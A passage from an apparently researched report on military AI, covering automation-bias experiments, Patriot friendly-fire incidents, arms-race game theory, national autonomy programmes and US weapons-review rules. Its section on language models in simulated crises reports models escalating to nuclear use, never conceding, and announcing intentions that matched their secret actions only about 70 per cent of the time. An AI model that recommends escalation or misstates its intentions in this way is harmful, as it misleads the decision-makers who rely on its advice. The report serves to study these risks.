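The "rejections" therefore probably include many cases where cadets kept an answer that was already right. A question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found much lower rates of both errors. People missed 3.9 per cent of opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled in 1.7 per cent of the cases where that could happen.

In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

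When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of all trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right. If their first answers were just as accurate in those trials, people changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. People became more confident when the robot agreed, though its agreement carried no information.

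This experiment differed from the cadets' in many ways, but it seems especially important that the cadets could look at the wing and tail again and compare them with the guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of a picture they had seen for 0.65 seconds. These participants' average confidence in their first answers was 55 per cent. An officer who sees only a label and a score is closer to their position than to the cadets'. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was not a model of real targeting procedures.

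### How Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of why. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

Patriot has two main firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it identifies threats but an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The rules for automatic firing came from Safeguard, an older system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers a lower and much more crowded part of the sky, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It came to trust the mode more after Patriot's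 apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and by 2002 official Army guidance made automatic mode the default.

Real targets for Patriot were extremely rare in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. Mistakes could therefore outnumber real targets, as in the earlier example of trucks on a road. If Patriot had misidentified one flight in 1,000, a rate made up for illustration, it would have raised 41 false alarms.

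Crews were poorly prepared to notice them. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced their training and experience since 1991, and the training emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence, and killed both men in the aircraft. Accounts differ on the main cause. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* cites a historian who says the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's faulty identification signal. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) says the inquiry found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment. These explanations are compatible, since a working signal might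 have saved the aircraft, and so might a Patriot crew with the time and training to question the classification.

Commanders then left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Patriot shot down the F-18 under this arrangement. Radio interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, so his order launched a missile. The missile's seeker searched for the false target and found the F-18 instead.

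An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

Requiring a person to approve each attack might not have prevented Patriot's mistaken attacks in 2003. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified radar track. They are probably referring to the Tornado, because Hawley writes that Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the F-18. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

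### Which remedies have evidence behind them

An explanation might help a reviewer spot a bad recommendation, but *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that explanations have sometimes failed to help people judge when to trust AI. Kahn and colleagues also warn that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to check the evidence independently. For example, an officer can check an explanation such as "Military trucks photographed here on 14 April", but "Matches the pattern of an ammunition store" gives no specific evidence to check.

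Confidence scores also have mixed results, since a high score can increase trust whether or not it is accurate. The West Point experiment studied a similar cue by telling participants how thoroughly their adviser, human or AI, had been tested. The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when told that testing had been extensive, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still under way. Participants from the public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

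Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of better judgement among the cadets. But the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so paying attention to the description could not have made anyone more accurate. The result still suggests that officers would use honest test results if they had them.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's. This makes disagreements visible, but it does not stop people from deferring to the software. Participants in all three target experiments answered first, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. None of the three experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

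Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea more directly in 2021, with 199 people making decisions about food. They tried designs in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so soldiers in a hurry might well want to switch them off.

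A second reviewer who never sees the first one's verdict may offer more protection. If two officers each independently catch half of the ten errors, 2.5 get through on average, compared with five if the second officer trusts the first. The 2.5 figure is optimistic, because officers who look at the same outdated photograph will tend to make the same mistake.

The evidence that an enforced delay helps on its own is weak. The Patriot standby rule created a pause, but the order that ended the pause also caused the missile to fire. The school strike in Minab suggested that extra time helps only if people use it for a specific check. They also have to know what will happen when the delay ends.

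Training looks promising, but the West Point experiment cannot prove that it works. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and more of them studied science or engineering. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to assign some cadets to the training at random. Hawley recommends practising on "tough cases" that teach crews when the system fails. After 2003 the Army began training Patriot crews to question the system's labels, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

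Operators might also do better with a system they know well. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes 2019 research in which teams performed better when people accurately understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. Knowing a particular system is different from knowing about AI in general. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, reliance on AI first rose and then fell as general knowledge of AI increased. Patriot crews have had little chance to learn their own system well, because the Army moves them to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

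Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers at first treat autonomous systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. A handler has to know what the dog does well and when to hold it back, and remains responsible for the results. Wood also separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral qualities. Software might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without taking account of the civilians beside them, so a good hit rate would not be a reason to trust it in a town.

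The proposal is a philosophical argument that nobody appears to have tested in combat. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect and expects people to eventually work with such systems as collaborators. A software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight, much faster than a dog's habits usually change. Handlers would need to retrain after each important update, and an army that updates its drones every week might not give them time.

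### People also make mistakes without AI

Comparing a person using AI with a perfect judge would be unfair. Holbrook and colleagues' participants got about 28 per cent of their first answers wrong before the robot offered an opinion, and the cadets got 23 per cent of their practice rounds, which had no time pressure, wrong.

Suppose an officer working alone misidentifies 15 of 100 targets, while the software misidentifies 10. Even if he catches only 5 per cent of the software's errors, 9.5 remain, which is fewer than he would make alone. But if he would have made only six errors alone, the same careless reliance leaves him with more errors than he would make without the software. Whether AI advice helps therefore depends on whether it is more accurate than the people using it, in the conditions where they use it, and on whether they can catch its errors.

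Faster approval can increase the number of mistaken attacks even when the error rate falls. If an officer working alone wrongly approves 15 of 100 targets, and software lets him approve 1,000 with an error rate of 9.5 per cent, he will wrongly approve 95, about six times as many. Whether that counts as an improvement depends partly on whether the army needed to attack the additional 900 targets.

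The experiments on identifying targets cannot show whether AI advice helps overall, because their advice was no better than chance. They measure how easily bad advice can mislead people, but provide little evidence about the benefits of good advice. A fair trial would give the same realistic cases to people alone, to the software alone and to both together. It would also count how many attacks each arrangement produced.

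Accidents cannot replace such a trial either. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both people aboard ejected safely. The case shows that such errors still happen, but not whether more or less automation would have prevented this one.

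### How far laboratory results apply to combat

Some laboratory studies probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. In studies of experts doing something close to their real work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. Targeting officers are more like these experts than the online workers, because they know the work and have strong reasons to get it right.

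Other features of combat could make the problem worse. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to produce the boredom or fatigue of a long shift. Its advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a reviewer who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row may stop expecting a bad one. Time pressure can also be greater in combat. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a pilot who supervises drones while flying and overlooks a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly listed as a target.

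Experiments also test people one at a time, without commanders. Patriot crews had orders, default settings and years of training that all encouraged them to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote them are at fault. A cadet who resists bad advice in a survey might still follow it in a unit whose commander expects 100 approved targets by morning.

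## Why rival militaries push autonomy further

The main military argument for more autonomy is speed. Reviewing a target carefully takes time, and a commander who expects to face a faster enemy may feel there isn't enough. When two sides can destroy each other, the side that senses and fires first has an advantage, so every step that needs human approval looks like a disadvantage. Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the Ukrainian AI company Winstars.AI, told RBC-Ukraine that reaction speed will be the first thing to change as AI develops.

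### What four seconds of approval cost

Suppose two armed robots meet at a road junction and the first to fire wins. They are identical except that one needs an operator's approval, which takes four seconds. The cost of those seconds depends on how much the rest of the process varies. If the time each robot takes to notice the other follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical spread) of *s* seconds, then:

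chance that the robot needing approval fires first = Φ(−4 / (s√2))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. When trees and bad video slow both robots unpredictably, *s* might be 20 seconds. The chance is then 44 per cent, and luck matters far more than the approval step. If better sensors cut *s* to one second, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. An army that automates sensing and aiming therefore makes the remaining human step look worse, even though its operators are no slower.

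The illustrative figures in the table show that few military tasks resemble such a duel. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away, because the Earth's curve hides it until then. If the missile travels at 1,000 metres a second and the ship has to fire before the missile comes within 10 kilometres, the crew has 18 seconds.

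| Task | Time available | Time for approval | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship against a supersonic missile | 18 seconds | 5 seconds | 28% |
| Drone against a truck nearing a tunnel | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | 5% |
| Interceptor against a slow attack drone 100 km away | 33 minutes | 15 seconds | under 1% |
| Planned strike on a building | 72 hours | 30 minutes | under 1% |

The speed argument is convincing for the ship but weak for a planned strike on the building. Another hour spent checking the school in Minab would have caused no military disadvantage. In planned strikes, speed matters mainly when a staff has hundreds of targets to review, and the problem then is too few reviewers.

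Ukraine's air defence has a similar problem. In March 2026 President Zelensky warned that AI weapons would soon speed up decisions until people could not react in time, according to Mediafax's *Zelenski avertizează că armele bazate pe inteligență artificială vor schimba războiul*. He recalled one night with almost 500 attacks and said that Ukraine needs about 1,000 interceptor drones a day. Spread over eight hours, 500 attacks come to about one a minute. Operators have time to approve the interception of a single slow drone, but many drones together could overwhelm them. Even so, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets in the last stage of interception. That suggests human approval is feasible in at least some of the work said to be too fast for it.

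### A model of two rivals

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show why two states might both automate even if neither likes the result. Suppose each state can choose either restraint, where a person approves every attack, or automation, where software selects and attacks targets. In each pair of invented scores below, the first is the state's own and the second is its rival's.

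| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival shows restraint, automating earns the state 4 instead of 3. If the rival automates, automating earns 2 instead of 1. Automating is always the better choice, so both states automate and end up with 2 each, although both would have had 3 if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint doesn't solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

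Now suppose that automating alone earns only 2.5, perhaps because the weapons sometimes hit friendly troops. If the rival restrains, restraint now pays better. If the rival automates, automation still does. The choice depends on *p*, the probability the state gives to its rival's restraint:

Restrain: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Automate: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Restraint scores higher only if *p* is above two thirds, so mutual restraint is stable only between states that trust each other that much. A government that puts *p* at 60 per cent will automate, and so will a rival that makes the same estimate.

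How high *p* has to be also depends on the score for restraining alone, which might be far below 1 for a country that could lose the war. If that score is −7 and the others are unchanged, *p* has to exceed about 95 per cent. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

Rivals also have to deal with each other for years, so a state can restrain for as long as its rival does and automate permanently once it catches the rival cheating. Under the original scores, a cheat earns 4 a year until the other side notices and 2 a year afterwards, against 3 a year for honest restraint. If a state values each year at δ times the year before, and cheating takes *k* years to discover, restraint holds only if:

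δᵏ ≥ ½

δ has to be at least 0.5 if cheating takes one year to discover, and at least 0.87 if it takes five. A government that discounts each year by 20 per cent (δ = 0.8) would therefore cheat in the five-year case. Mutual restraint depends heavily on how quickly each side can find out what the other is doing.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check software

During the Cold War, satellites photographed missile silos and bombers, and inspectors counted them. Neither method can verify an approval step that exists only as a software setting. A weapon without an antenna can't receive approval by radio after launch, but the presence of an antenna doesn't prove that anybody uses it.

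Inspectors could learn more by reading the code, but they would also learn what the drone's target recognition looks for and how to fool it. An army would therefore be reluctant to show its code to an enemy. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the drones run the code they read. They could do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the program. That works for the drones the owner presents, but the owner can load different software after the inspectors leave.

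Testing has the same weakness. A drone might request approval in every test but stop requesting it when its link fails or its owner enters a code. Signed records of each approval would help investigators after an attack, provided the owner kept them honestly and handed them over. A state that restrains itself may therefore be unable to prove it, so its rival has little reason to raise *p*.

These difficulties apply to promises about software, but states can more easily check limits on things they can see, such as the number of large drones at a base or their distance from a border. Such limits might lower the danger even without an agreement on who approves a strike.

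### What the United States has ordered and what it has funded

American conduct fits part of the model. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for drones and robots from all the services, and launched Project Agincourt, a team with a year to set it up. According to the National Law Review, his memorandum of the same day gives an existing Pentagon office power to coordinate spending on autonomy, recommend where to move money and test a faster procurement process. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of that office by early July.

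The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets the timetable. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial operational capability, its first usable form, by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review instead says the president can create one under existing law, though he must notify Congress, and that only the special powers over budgets and buying may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command.

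Some orders are already in effect. On 1 October the acting Army secretary directed the Army to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems, among other things, by fiscal year 2028. He also ordered a new Army command for such systems and more careers in robotics. These orders are stronger evidence of intent than a speech, but the word "autonomous" in an order's title doesn't establish who will approve a strike. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". An army could do both with a person approving every attack.

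Most of the money is a request. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the $53.6 billion sought for the Drone Dominance programme in fiscal year 2027:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
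| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Only 8 per cent is specifically for autonomy, although some of the other money would pay for software. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* gives a slightly higher total of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would be about 240 times the $225 million the group began with in late 2025.

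In October Hegseth spoke of roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. Adding this to the $53.6 billion would almost certainly count the same money twice. ExecutiveGov presents the two figures as separate, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $53.6 billion inside the same $350 billion package that Hegseth was promoting. The administration wants to pass that package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

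Congress has offered much less. The House passed a budget resolution with $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the future of the whole defence budget uncertain. Hegseth needs Congress to appropriate the full amount, which he has promised to get "come hell or high water", according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026).

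Even approved money can take a long time to reach factories. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the government had committed only half of the previous reconciliation package's funds almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee argues that manufacturers need steady annual budgets before they will invest in production.

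In December 2025 the Pentagon began a smaller programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Hegseth eventually wants millions of autonomous systems. If the Pentagon gets close to that number, a shortage of operators may push it towards more autonomy even where a few seconds of delay make no difference.

### China, Russia and Ukraine

China's military doctrine distinguishes mechanised warfare, "informatized" warfare built on networks and data, and "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up or takes over much of the sensing, planning and fighting. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania reported that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds. Parts of both militaries therefore reason alike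 about speed, but this does not show which weapons China would allow to fire without approval.

Procurement requests are better evidence. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022, which found prototypes of AI that can pilot uncrewed vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets. A request may never lead to a working weapon, but thousands of them show that the military is trying to acquire the technology. State television's videos of armed robot dogs and an imagined drone carrier in orbit are much weaker evidence.

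Russia has been open about its reluctance to accept limits. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, while Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". In September 2024, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia's armed forces had received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that output would grow roughly tenfold in 2024. These figures cover drones of all kinds, including many that need a pilot, so they give little indication of how many choose their own targets.

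Russia may be able to add autonomy without a large new programme, because the computer in the Molniya drones that Ukraine recovered costs only a few hundred dollars. In iDNES.cz's *Příští rok již možná povede válku AI*, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov predicts that Russia will soon install similar technology in long-range Shahed-type drones. He is an official on the opposing side, but the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia gives his forecast some support.

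Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI rather than people might begin to decide what happens on the battlefield as early as 2027, and that Ukraine needs peace before then. He was calling for peace, so he had reason to stress the danger. Ukrainian manufacturers were more moderate, telling RBC-Ukraine that this shift has already begun but that a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire in most combat systems.

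The most ambitious Ukrainian plan comes from outside the government. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July, launched an "Army of Robots" on 26 September. Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026) reports that he wants a humanoid-like robot to achieve a confirmed result in combat within six months. By the end of the first year, he wants robots to do the most dangerous part of an assault with no infantry beside them. He says he has some funds for the first two or three companies. The humanoids in his launch video were AI-generated, and the ground robots that now carry supplies almost always have a human operator.

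The project's material describes autonomy in two different ways. Its website says that Russia copies technology quickly and that the answer is "full autonomy", according to NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026), but the narrator of the project's video says, "People control the systems from a safe distance". The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* adds that soldiers still have to occupy the ground after assaults by robots alone.

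Fedorov treats fast Russian copying as a reason to hurry, but in the model it can also be a reason for restraint. If a state that automates alone scores 4, but its rival copies the weapon after six months and both then score 2, the first state averages 2.2 over five years and the state that restrained averages 1.9. Mutual restraint still scores 3, and restraint now becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 11 per cent, because neither side gains or loses much from a short lead. This assumes that six months cannot decide the war, and a country that might lose a city in that time will not average its score over five years.

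Hegseth's historical example has a similar problem. He named Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war.

### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, strictly defined, rivals build up arms unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that spending on military AI was too small to qualify, though he feared that competition could lead armies to neglect safety. The American request of 2026, at $53.6 billion, is much harder to call small, but it is under 4 per cent of the proposed $1.45 trillion defence budget. The Senate committee's $6.2 billion is about 0.6 per cent of its bill. Much of the money would buy cheap drones and defences against them, which armies would want even if a person piloted every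 drone.

States also automate for reasons unrelated to a rival's software. Ukraine wants to keep soldiers off roads that drones monitor. The Georgetown researchers suggest that China's leaders want automation partly because they increasingly distrust their own commanders. Hiebert writes that more than half of the country's top officers have lost their posts since an anti-corruption campaign began in 2022. A leadership with that motive might automate even if the United States promised not to, so it would be a mistake to use the model to explain its choice as a response to Washington.

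Commanders care about more than a weapon's speed, because they have to answer for it if it hits their own troops and need to know what it will do before they can plan around it. American commanders gave up speed in the middle of a war with the Patriot standby rule of 2003, even though the Patriot was defending against missiles.

Unreliable autonomy can also lose battles. Suppose an army sends 100 drones against a column that contains inflatable decoys. If the drones don't need approval to attack, every drone attacks something, but only 45 hit a real vehicle. If operators must approve each attack, 20 drones lose their targets during the wait, but operators recognise many of the decoys and 56 of the other 80 drones hit real vehicles, so the slower force does more damage. An enemy that discovers how the software identifies targets can add more decoys, and a mistake in shared software affects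 every drone, whereas operators do not all make the same mistake.

Companies that sell autonomy also gain if governments believe they are in a race and that delay is dangerous. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, is the first lead investor in Fedorov's new defence investment firm, according to Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026), and Ukraine's war effort already uses Palantir's products. These business interests are a reason to ask for test results before accepting a claim that only full autonomy will work, though they don't make Fedorov wrong about Russia, whose ability to copy drones is a real problem for Ukraine.

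The evidence partly supports the model. In Ukraine, each side clearly responds to the other's jamming and drones, which fits the model. Public documents show that the United States and China have similar ambitions and are investing more, but they rarely show that either country decided to remove human approval in response to the other.

### When machines react to machines

If both sides automate, their systems will respond to each other, and two rules that look sensible separately can produce a result nobody wants. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same out-of-print book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, and the book was listed at more than $23 million before people stepped in.

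Two fleets could do the same with drones. Suppose fleet A launches 1.3 drones for every drone it sees from fleet B, and B launches 0.9 for every one it sees from A:

1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17

Each exchange raises the numbers by 17 per cent, so ten drones become about 100 after 15 exchanges. The numbers grow even though B's software is set cautiously and always sends fewer drones than it detects. They shrink only if the two factors multiply to less than one, and neither fleet has access to the other's factor.

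At four seconds per exchange, the fleets reach 100 drones in one minute. If officers take ten minutes over each response, the same growth takes two and a half hours, long enough for somebody to call the other side. Stock markets halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no higher authority can halt both rival fleets. A human approval step can provide some of the same protection, as long as the person may refuse and has time to understand what is happening.

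No public record shows two autonomous forces escalating a real conflict in this way. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a wargame with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. They also warned that machines may be worse than people at recognising a signal meant to calm a crisis. One game cannot show how often this would happen. People have also escalated wars without autonomous software, so these systems need to be compared with real officers under pressure.

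### Language models in simulated crises

Armies use language models to summarise intelligence and draft options, though not to steer these fleets, so researchers have tested what the models recommend in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames among invented countries, often suddenly and unpredictably. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

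In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcements matched the actions about 70 per cent of the time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

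At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter greatly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he accepts that he cannot fully separate their effects from those of the scenarios. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war twice, but both times the simulated accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

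The game's rules and setup may have encouraged some of this behavior. One of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant profile. Every game also ended with a winner, and if neither side had defeated the other outright, the one with the better final position won. A model that made concessions would therefore have tended to lose. No humans played the same game, so the results cannot show that officers would have behaved more gently.

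Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a much simpler test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers. They recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

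This looks far more restrained than Payne's games, but part of the gap comes from the counting. Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of doing so on each turn would do it at least once in about 28 per cent of such games:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

A large difference remains. Payne's models had a game to win against an opponent and a memory of earlier turns, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered one multiple-choice question at a time.

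The inconsistency may be the more practical concern for a commander. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

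The share of nuclear threats and strikes also varied with the country the model advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also had no expert answers for comparison, used only English, and left out options such as asking for more information.

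Language can also change the advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only the language of the instructions varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The game made a strike unusually attractive, because only one side had nuclear weapons and using them won the game immediately. Still, allies who ask the same question in different languages could get different advice.

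Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model's recommendation would not launch a weapon by itself. It could still influence the person who decides, but none of these experiments measured that influence. To measure it, researchers would have to give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, vary whether the advice was aggressive, and compare the officers' choices.

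## National rules and company contracts that set the human role

US policy does not forbid weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have wrongly described the policy as a ban. An American government that fears a faster rival could therefore field such weapons without changing its rules. How much the directive would restrain that government depends on which weapons need approval and what the officials must check first.

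### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon has to pass one review before formal development and another before fielding, and three officials have to approve it each time. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but no major new limits on development.

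The table applies the Department of Defense's text to some invented weapons.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only trucks an operator has selected | No |
| The same drone with a second mode, meant for use, in which it selects trucks itself | Yes |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack | No |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from enemy drones | No |
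| Either gun, if it may select people as targets | Yes |
| Autonomous device that stops vehicles' engines without physical force | No |

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed ships and bases, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. It could apply to the Bullfrog machine gun on a self-driving buggy, if an operator could stop the gun and the gun selected only objects as targets. Both exemptions are limited to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but equipment can have people inside, as did the aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, killing three airmen.

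An approval covers only the weapon the officials reviewed. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, it needs a new review. Moving a truck-hunting drone from desert roads to a city would probably count as such a change. Retraining the drone's classifier on another 10,000 pictures is a less clear case, since the directive gives no measure of "substantially".

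The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and software for cyberattacks. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also does not cover targeting software such as Maven, unless it is part of a weapon system.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements or the basic requirement for human judgement. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

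The public learns very little about these reviews. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through one, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. The Pentagon may have had no weapon that needed review, kept the reviews secret, or categorized its weapons in ways that avoided review.

### What the tests have to show

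Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both pass tests, even if they need no senior review. Testers must try them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by putting out decoys, and look for unexpected behaviour. If a weapon needs senior review, the reviewing officials must also verify before it reaches the troops that trained operators can understand its controls, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

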